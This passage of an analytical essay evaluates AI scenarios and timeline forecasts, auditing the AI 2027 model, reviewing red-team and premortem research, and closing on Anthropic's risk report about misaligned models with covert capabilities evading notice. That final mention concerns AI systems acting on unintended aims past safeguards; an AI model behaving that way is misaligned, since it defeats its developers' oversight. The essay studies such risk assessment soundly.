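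The process was mostly poor. People with no link to the organisations or communities concerned wrote 77% of the scenarios, and decision-makers from those communities helped with only 25 scenarios, in five publications. Five organisations revisited their scenarios before the end of the first wave. One of them, the accountancy firm PwC, updated its data but reprinted its two scenarios word for word. The content was mixed. About 63% of the scenarios explored possible futures rather than preferred ones, which Crawford and Wright count as good. But 83% were simple, often a single paragraph or a few bullet points, and 66% were for a general audience.

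Crawford and Wright report that 16 publications, or 7.5% of the dataset, included implications for action, but they calculated that percentage by dividing a number of publications by a number of scenarios. The correct share is 37% of the 43 publications. The Economist Intelligence Unit wrote 48 of the scenarios, more than a fifth of the total, so its house style affects every percentage based on scenarios.

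The larger limitation is that Crawford and Wright decided in advance what counted as quality. They could not find out whether any of the scenarios helped anyone, and they did not compare them with what happened. Some of the scenarios looked only a few weeks ahead, so at least some can now be checked. If the scenarios made with a better process also proved more accurate, that would be useful evidence for people judging AI scenarios in advance.

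Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, built a tool for rating scenarios used in crisis management. They took their criteria from the foresight literature and added creativity, because they argue that a good scenario needs imagination as well as critical thinking. They had scholars and practitioners apply the method to measure inter-rater reliability before using it on a larger set of scenarios. Testing reliability first is right, because it shows whether people can apply the criteria consistently before anyone relies on the scores. However, the test measures agreement, not accuracy, and agreement about crisis scenarios may not carry over to AI, because raters can compare a flood scenario with past floods but have no past superintelligence to compare with *AI 2027*.

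### Use and learning instead of accuracy

People who evaluate foresight programmes often deliberately leave out accuracy. Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) write in the Association of Professional Futurists' *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report* that predictiveness is not a desired impact of foresight, and that evaluators do not need it. One reason they give is that successful foresight may prevent the event it warned about.

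An evaluation of a foresight exercise can start with a theory of change, a written account of how the exercise should lead, step by step, to better decisions. Evaluators can then check the early steps without waiting to see how the future turns out. *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight* (Gardner, Barela and Bontoux, 2024) turns this into questions for scenario projects. Soon after the project, evaluators ask whether the scenarios were good enough for their purpose and whether participants now understand the future differently. Later they ask whether the scenarios informed strategy and decisions, and eventually whether those decisions made an organisation or community better off.

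The later questions are harder to answer because a decision has many causes. The guide recommends contribution analysis, in which evaluators set out how the scenario is claimed to have led to the decision and test that account against evidence. They then judge whether the scenario probably contributed, without trying to prove that it was the sole cause.

In practice, futurists do little of this. The task force reported that 30% of APF members evaluated their own work in 2021. When it asked about obstacles, 35% of the responses concerned money, staff time and organisational support, and 10% concerned clients' lack of interest in long-term results. The task force had not tested its evaluation frameworks with users when it published them.

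*Predicting, deciding, learning* (Hulme and Dessai, 2008) keeps accuracy as one of three tests for national climate scenarios. The tests are whether the future turned out as described (prediction), whether people made good decisions with the scenarios (decision), and whether people came to understand the subject better (learning). The paper also distinguishes between scenarios as products, which may be valuable however they were made, and scenarios as processes, which may benefit the people involved even if the finished document is useless.

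For GO-Science's AI scenarios, the prediction test would involve comparing the five futures with 2030. The decision test would involve checking whether departments chose better policies, and the learning test whether officials understood AI better. Only the learning test could produce a result fairly quickly, but it is also the test that scenarios could most easily pass for the wrong reasons.

A persuasive scenario can make readers' beliefs less accurate. Suppose a reader of CFG's "Plateau" scenario in 2025 had raised their estimate that AI progress would stall by the end of 2026 from 20% to 60%. Progress did not stall, so their Brier score would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.36. An evaluator who asked only whether the scenario had changed the reader's thinking would have counted it a success. The criterion of challenge has the same flaw, because a scenario can meet it by contradicting readers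 who are right.

Presentation can make this worse. Fazer's planners asked a language model to make a scenario "more captivating", and Unum, a British insurer, turned its scenarios into three-minute videos. Ramirez and colleagues say the videos helped Unum's executives reach a shared understanding quickly. That may be true, but executives can agree on something mistaken, and adding vivid details makes a story more convincing but less likely. Managers from Fazer and Unum are among the article's co-authors, so it is not an independent evaluation.

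The opposite failure is that readers learn nothing. Crawford and Wright quote the futurist Graham Molitor's complaint that scenarios written in reaction to a crisis "merely reinforce what participants already basically knew". Evaluators could check for both failures by asking readers for probabilities on a few near-term questions before and after they read a scenario, then scoring both sets once the outcomes are known. That would show whether the scenario had impressed readers without making them more accurate.

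### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations published an unusually detailed account of how it made its AI scenarios, so outsiders can apply most of the six criteria to them. The team began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI (its tables name only 22) and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After expert feedback, the team developed these stories into five scenarios with two endings each.

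The project's best feature is its openness about method, which lets readers find mistakes. For example, one rule discards futures that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. CFG's table defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rule describes a lead of at least a year. Under the table's definition, the rule discards futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, because an American developer that is behind also counts as less than a year ahead. Under the other definition, it discards futures in which an American company is well ahead of everyone. Both kinds of future are consistent, and policymakers would want to hear about them.

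Another rule is meant to drop futures in which powerful open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. As written, it drops futures in which guardrails against misuse fail, which the team wanted to keep. These may be slips in the write-up that had no effect on the scenarios. But applied as written, the four published rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then used judgment to cut these to about ten stories. It describes that judgment only in general terms, so this step is the hardest to retrace.

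To check plausibility, CFG relied on its own discussions and on about 20 outside experts, and it excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. The team first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. After reviewers argued that countries might instead settle into a long, cautious rivalry, CFG wrote an ending for each. One of its rules treats a government-led arms race as unrealistic unless AI has already automated AI research. That seems too strict, because governments can start racing when they expect a breakthrough.

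CFG let relevance override likelihood when choosing its scenarios. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG did not consider those futures unlikely, but it thought misuse was the more useful case for policymakers. This is a reasonable choice for a planning exercise, but the number of endings in which something goes wrong therefore does not show how likely that is. The team considered giving probabilities but decided against it, so the scenarios contain no other guide to likelihood.

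It is unclear whether the scenarios challenge their readers, because the method has no step for finding out what policymakers already assumed. The endings range from a licensed utopia to a war over Taiwan, but the openings are much more alike. Where two scenarios shared an early path, CFG used the same text for both until an event separated them. Its estimates of how far AI has automated AI research are also the same in "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" until 2027, so a policymaker could not have used that measure through 2026 to tell which of the two was coming.

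## Auditing the assumptions

A scenario can be plausible, consistent and openly documented, and still depend on a single doubtful claim. In an *assumption audit*, the auditor looks for such a claim by listing what the conclusion depends on and checking how changing each item affects the conclusion.

### How an audit works

An audit needs a conclusion precise enough to change. "There is an even chance of this by 2028" will do, but "this could come soon" won't. The auditor then takes four steps:

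1. Extract the claims that the conclusion needs, including any that the authors left unstated. To test a claim, suppose it is false and see whether the conclusion still follows.
2. Mark each claim as evidence (someone measured it), an estimate (someone worked it out from measurements by a method that others could repeat) or a guess.
3. Change one claim at a time, across the range of values that informed people believe, and leave the others alone.
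4. Record how far the conclusion moves each time.

The claims most worth arguing about are guesses that move the conclusion a lot. A guess that hardly moves it can stay a guess.

Intelligence analysts do a version of this without numbers, called the *key assumptions check*. As described in a 2009 US government primer, analysts write down their current judgment and list every premise it needs, stated or not. They ask why each premise must be true, and keep only those the judgment would fail without. Then they note how confident they are in each and what could undermine it.

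The primer's example is the sniper case of October 2002, in which ten people died around Washington. Police were looking for a white man acting alone, probably with military training, in a white van. The primer's check of these assumptions treats the van as only a possibility, because it came from a witness, and counts ruling out suspects who aren't white as a risk. The killers were a man and a teenager, both black, in a blue car. But the example was written after this was known, so it illustrates the technique without showing that analysts would have caught the errors at the time.

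James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a related method, *assumption-based planning*, for the US Army. They call an assumption *load-bearing* if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and *vulnerable* if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. *AI 2040*, for example, depends on the United States and China both signing a deal. That assumption is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because either government could refuse or later withdraw. The plan also depends on AI training needing a lot of computing power, an assumption that is load-bearing but probably less vulnerable.

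Planners concentrate on assumptions that the plan depends on and that could fail. For each one, they choose warning signs to watch for, look for ways to keep it true, and prepare for its failure. For *AI 2040*, that would include deciding what the United States should do if China refuses to sign. This would be a first step towards testing the plan against several futures.

### What the AI 2027 model computed

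The code for the forecasts in *AI 2027* is public, so outsiders can audit them in detail. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal audited the timelines model, about 300 lines of code that forecast when the first *superhuman coder* would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

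The model starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The simpler version of the model extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supplied most of the numbers.

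| Claim | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes in every run | Evidence from METR's tests |
| Time for the first doubling | About 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 | Estimate from recent models |
| Time for later doublings | About a 40% chance that it stays the same, and about 40% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Guess |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) | Guess |
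| How much AI speeds up AI research | About 1.1 times at the start, then rising | Estimate, partly from opinion |

The program repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs and calculated an arrival date from each set, producing a range of dates. The team preferred a second version, which started later, stopped extending the trend earlier, and then added the forecasters' estimates of how long the remaining obstacles would take. At their central estimates, the trend took about 18 months and the obstacles about 24.

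### Infinitely many doublings in five years

Titotal's main objection was to the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The second then takes 5.4 months and the third 4.86. The time in months for *n* doublings is

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 60 months without reaching it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five years. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the five-year limit is the same for an AI that starts at 15 minutes and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds. With the model's own first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months.

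The next table shows how long the curve takes to get from 15 minutes to each forecaster's threshold, assuming the first doubling takes 6 months and a working year has 2,000 hours. Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. The figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
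|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 98 | Never |
| 5% | 48 | 68 | 120 |
| 10% | 39 | 49 | 60 |
| 15% | 32 | 37 | 40 |
| 20% | 27 | 29 | 30 |

Raising the percentage from 5% to 15% brings Lifland's threshold forward by 31 months, whereas doubling the starting horizon brings it forward by at most 6 months. But the model used exactly 10% in every run, so its range of dates left out one of its largest uncertainties. It also fixed the starting horizon, which mattered less.

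The accelerating curve also hides disagreement about the threshold. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. If every doubling takes 6 months, their dates are 38 months apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap is only 10 months, and at 20% it is under three. An auditor who used the accelerating curve and changed only the threshold would wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

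A Reddit user tested the program by starting it at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the model wasn't designed for such a start, and that a model of a singularity may reasonably produce nonsense beyond it. The program also stopped using the curve once it reached the threshold, before the horizon became infinite. These points are fair, but they don't explain why the curve should have this shape. The test shows that the model's earliest dates depended mostly on the assumed shape and only slightly on the measured starting point.

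### Where the write-up and the code differed

The write-up called one of the curves "exponential", meaning that every doubling takes the same time. But the program sped up every curve to allow for AI helping with AI research, so even this one accelerated. In the preferred version, removing the speed-up moved Lifland's median four years later.

Titotal tested the formula for how much AI accelerates research by applying it to past years, a check anyone can run without waiting for the outcome. The formula implied that progress was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped it up by 3–30%. The forecasters had set the current multiplier at 1.1 to match his estimate, but the formula put the 2022 multiplier well below 1, when it should have been about 1.

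The preferred version starts when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks. The write-up explained how the team had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict that date, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first called the write-up's account false, then found the forecasters' ranges in one of its tables and apologised, though he still thought the text misleading.

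An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and the team had assumed one of 2.0 on the RE-Bench scale. They reported that varying it between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But they were forecasting when the score would reach 1.5, and a ceiling below that would have meant it never did. Lifland replied that a low ceiling was implausible because known solutions already scored 1.0 and higher scores seemed possible. He may well have been right, but the test could not have found a problem because it only tried ceilings above 1.5.

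The most widely shared graph of the forecast was not generated by the forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the code used 10%. An early version also showed one AI model with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest data points, which fitted the curve badly. After plotting actual runs of the forecasting model in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, as in the story, Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent them.

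One of the team's arguments for acceleration was backwards. AI companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and the team took this as a sign that the trend was steeper than it looked. Titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make releases come closer together than the improvements behind them, so the true trend would be less steep.

### Other curves through the same points

METR's data had only 11 points. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they fitted. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

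He then drew six curves, each based on a plausible account of which data points to trust. On METR's steady trend, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. On the fastest curve it would reach both in mid-2026, and on a curve that levels off it would never reach either. Titotal endorsed none of the curves. He argued that forecasters could not tell from the data which one was right, so their choice depended on their other beliefs.

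FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines forecast. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters recalls that his team adapted the same models as Lifland and Jurkovic but got a median of 2032 for superhuman coders, while their versions gave 2027 or 2028. His team expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow things down. Since the same framework produced both results, it can't by itself justify 2027. In April 2026, after a year in which much of the *AI 2027* story had started to resemble real events, the forecaster moved his estimate by only one year, to 2031.

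### What the authors accepted and how their forecasts moved

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the graph was unfaithful to the model, that the argument about release delays should be removed, and that the write-up should have explained the accelerating "exponential" curve and the adjusted RE-Bench dates. They also thought RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model.

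They defended the rest. Lifland thought that a forecast should include important factors even when nobody has measured them, and that forecasters should adjust fitted numbers by judgment. He still expected task lengths to grow faster than exponentially, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He said that even without that assumption, the model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the audit would not move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

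Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of his and Kokotajlo's medians. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates in the table come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

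| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (*AI 2027* published) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrected model (Lifland); slower progress than expected (Kokotajlo) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Replacement model (mainly Lifland) |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |

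The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model, put full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo had not had time to examine the part of titotal's audit about this speedup when they replied.

Later forecasts erred in the other direction, underestimating how much AI would speed up progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them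 now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Titotal was right that the speed-up was poorly supported, but that didn't show whether it was too high or too low. If AGI does arrive in 2027 or 2028, Kokotajlo's median from before the audit will have been closer than the ones he held after it, even though he had better reasons for the later ones. The new forecast also depends on an assumption that may be wrong, because METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its share would be about 1.2, which is much less remarkable than 1.7.

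The team has meanwhile made its method easier to audit. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that nobody is sure what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or even whether any finite one would. It therefore adds a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and full automation at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated around May 2028.

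A reader can audit that forecast with a calculator. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure from the full model, adds less than four months. But the estimates of current uplift in the update range from 1.04, the low figure in a METR study, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Using 4 brings the date forward to about September 2027, and using 1.04 pushes it back to about spring 2030. Finding out how much faster programmers work today would therefore be a better use of time than more research on the required uplift.

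### Whether a flawed model is worth publishing

Lifland called the original model the "least bad" available and argued that publishing it let others see where the dates came from and improve on them. Mowshowitz agrees with titotal that the model expressed too little uncertainty, but objects that titotal holds it to the standards of physics. He argues that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that most other forecasts would fail the same audit sooner because the forecasters made up their numbers. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as a reason for traditional peer review, but Mowshowitz replies that the public critique served as peer review.

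Titotal objected mainly to people treating a rough model as rigorous research, and he had seen some base life decisions on it. He advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Defenders of the forecast reply that anyone who ignores it is still relying on a forecast, usually an unstated one in which little changes. They add that in government, a plan suited to AGI in three years may have little in common with one suited to AGI in thirty.

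These arguments justify publishing the model, but not how the team presented it. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and few can have read the code. The graphs and research supplements gave the others a reason to trust the date, but the graphs mostly showed what the forecasters already believed. Lifland accepted that having so many hand-chosen inputs was a reason for distrust, and that the timelines forecast had no prominent warning about them. He hesitated to add one because he feared that readers outside his circle would then dismiss the forecast altogether.

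### What an audit can miss

Changing the inputs of a model can't reveal a factor that isn't in it. Until August 2026, the team's models left out the time companies need to train new systems after finding better methods. Lifland tries to allow for such gaps by moving his own forecast later than the model's. In 2025, the model's median date for the arrival of superhuman coders was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought the adjustment had been right. But leaving out a factor can also make a forecast too late.

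In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that the November forecast may be missing the effect of growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, but it had not ruled out this factor. He cites a model in which doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He also points out that METR's findings concern AI research and are not evidence that an AI that excels at it would soon match experts in every other field.

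Tadepalli also shows that a useful way to test an assumption that is hard to judge directly is to work out what else would have to be true. He had earlier assumed that AI made each Anthropic researcher 7 times faster. By his calculation, a company with that uplift would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. This comparison involves two companies and uses a fairly old model as the alternative, so it doesn't establish Anthropic's true figure, but it is a good reason to doubt 7.

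An auditor can also share the authors' mistakes. Titotal rejected the team's curves but drew his own through METR's data, as METR and FutureSearch had. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He finds that, at 80% success, the time horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the curves would have the right growth rate but reach each threshold too early. But Naam finds that the ratios are growing, which would make every curve drawn through METR's data, including titotal's, too steep.

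Agreement between methods may be less reassuring than it looks when one person chose the inputs for all of them. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him almost the same date for the automation of coding, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the update says that the team may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. It would be a better test if different people chose the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results.

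Most AI scenarios and threat models have no code to inspect. An auditor can still list the claims and suppose each one false, but can't measure how much the conclusion changes, and two auditors may not even extract the same list. In a pathway without probabilities, such as Sienicki and Sienicki's, changing one step can break the chain but can't make it more or less likely by a stated amount. Most of *AI 2027* can't be measured this way either. Titotal audited the scenario's forecast of when superhuman coders arrive, but the account of how the American and Chinese governments then behave is prose. Critics will therefore tend to find more errors in the parts that authors document best, so a long list of known errors is not a good reason to prefer a rival scenario that nobody can check.

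## Red teams and outside reviewers

An assumption audit can miss whatever the authors missed, so organisations also assign a *red team* to attack a plan, an argument or an estimate. AI companies usually use the term for people who attack a model to find unsafe behaviour, but here the target is a document.

### Forms of challenge

| Form | Who does it | What they start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
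| Devil's advocate | A colleague, told to disagree | The draft judgment | The best case against it |
| Rival team | A separate group | The same evidence as the authors | A competing judgment |
| Premortem | Usually the authors | The plan, and the news that it has failed | Reasons for the failure |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Usually the authors | Several explanations and a list of evidence | A ranking by how much evidence counts against each |
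| Outside review | People who don't answer to the authors | The document, and whatever else the authors share | A verdict on the argument, and sometimes on the conclusion |

*AI 2040* proposes a US–China deal, and the plan could be tested in several ways. A devil's advocate would argue that China will never sign. A rival team would write its own plan from the same facts. In a premortem, the plan's writers would imagine that it is 2032 and the deal has collapsed, and each would write down why it failed before hearing the others' answers. An outside reviewer would judge whether the plan's reasons support its recommendations.

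Analysis of competing hypotheses suits questions with several possible explanations, such as why an AI company's research has sped up. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), developed it to stop analysts from collecting support for their favourite explanation. Analysts list all reasonable explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They drop items that fit every explanation equally well. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence for them.

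That last rule can mislead. Suppose analysts initially think better AI tools and more computing power are equally likely explanations for the faster research. Two items of evidence count slightly against the tools, because each is 0.8 times as likely if the tools are responsible as if computing power is. A third counts heavily against computing power, because it is ten times as likely if the tools are responsible. If the items are independent, the odds in favour of the tools are 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to 1, or about 86%. Someone who only counted the items against each explanation would pick computing power, which has one against it while the tools have two. Heuer warned analysts not to let the grid decide for them, but if they follow that advice, the technique's benefit depends on the judgment it was meant to discipline.

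### Tests of competing hypotheses

The best experiments give analysts problems for which researchers can calculate the correct probabilities. In one, analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, given how common various characteristics were in each tribe.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just been trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses and used it with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured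 hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The two papers share authors and use similar tasks, so their findings are not fully independent.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), an experiment on a realistic case, the technique reduced confirmation bias only among participants without professional experience in analysis.

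Simple arithmetic helped the analysts much more than the grid did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together these two steps, which required no training, cut the average error by 61%. This suggests collecting separate probabilities for an AI scenario from several people before asking them to debate it.

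These experiments test only part of the technique, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses and all the evidence. People writing an AI threat model have to think of the hypotheses themselves. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), examined real intelligence reports. Reports that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes. But this was a small pilot, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that were more open to begin with. The study also found that the agencies were using the techniques more and more without systematically evaluating whether they worked.

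Coulthart (2017) reviewed research on twelve such techniques in *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques*. He found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which fits the arithmetic above. Face-to-face collaboration made groups less creative. Conflict improved their analysis, which is the most encouraging finding for red teams, though the kind of conflict matters a good deal.

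### Assigned and sincere dissent

Appointing someone to disagree is better than nothing. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), groups of business students analysed a company's strategy. Judges rated the quality of recommendations more highly when groups used devil's advocacy than when they sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with the experience, which may be why organisations keep using consensus. However, nobody could check whether the recommended strategies would have worked.

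Sincere dissenters seem to help groups more than people assigned to disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. In a companion study, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, a study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that genuine disagreement did more than an appointed advocate to reduce groups' tendency to look for information that supported their first preference.

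One explanation is that people discount an objection when they know the speaker doesn't believe it. A devil's advocate can also stop when the meeting ends, whereas a sincere critic will keep raising the objection. An AI company that wants its threat model challenged would therefore do better to find someone who thinks it is wrong. Titotal, who audited the *AI 2027* timelines model, was such a critic.

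### What a premortem changes

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. His source, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989), does not support this. They studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, and had no way to check whether the reasons were right. Certainty about the outcome also seems to have mattered more than whether people imagined it in the past or the future.

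Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked 178 people to use one of five methods to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The methods included a premortem and listing the plan's weaknesses. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Suppose a premortem lowers someone's confidence in a plan from 90% to 70%. If such plans succeed 75% of the time, the expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.19. If they succeed 90% of the time, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. Planners are often overconfident, so premortems probably help on average, but this experiment could not show that.

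A premortem pushes a forecast in whichever direction the organiser chooses. If forecasters in 2025 had imagined that their AI forecast failed because progress was slower than predicted, they would have found plenty of reasons and made their forecast worse. A forecast needs at least two premortems, one for each direction in which it could be wrong.

### Team B

In 1976 a rival team made this mistake on a large scale. Critics, including the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, had argued that the CIA underestimated Soviet nuclear forces, and it had underestimated the growth in missile numbers in the 1960s. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved an experiment in which outside experts would use the agency's information to write a competing assessment. One of the three panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic objectives and became famous as Team B.

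Team B's members sincerely disagreed with the CIA. The organisers had picked people who took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agency did. They concluded that the agency had seriously misjudged Soviet intentions by paying too much attention to hardware, and that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

On several points that people could later check, Team B did worse than the analysts it was correcting. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. In *Team B*, Cahn and Prados (1993) put the real number at 235. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without sound, yet suggested that such systems might already be in service. Finding no evidence should have made the team at least slightly less confident that such systems existed, unless its search could not have found any.

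The CIA found in 1989 that all its own main estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team B was therefore pushing against the agency's underestimates from the previous decade at a time when the agency was overestimating. Pipes continued to defend the report, mostly on Soviet intentions, which are much harder to check than forecasts of bomber numbers.

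The experiment had no second rival team that thought the CIA too alarmist, and nobody asked either side for probabilities that could be scored later. Either would have been easy to add. Team B's conclusions leaked to the press and were used to argue against arms control, so the challenge had political effects long before anyone could tell who was right. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend building forecasting methods into red-team analysis, which would at least leave a record that others could grade.

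### How much outside reviewers catch

For many AI documents, independent review is the only one of these methods that outsiders hear about, but evidence from other fields suggests it is less reliable than it sounds. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect*, sent 607 reviewers for a medical journal papers that each contained nine major errors inserted by the researchers. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine.

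More reviewers help. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, three reviewers would together find about 64% of them. In practice some errors are easier to spot than others, so three reviewers will often find the same ones and together find fewer than 64%.

Reviewers also have to read the material. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its maker, BAE Systems, had prepared a *safety case*, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that about 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still open and 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

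### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies now publish documents much like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, and its section on misalignment is about models that act on aims their developer didn't intend. The section makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

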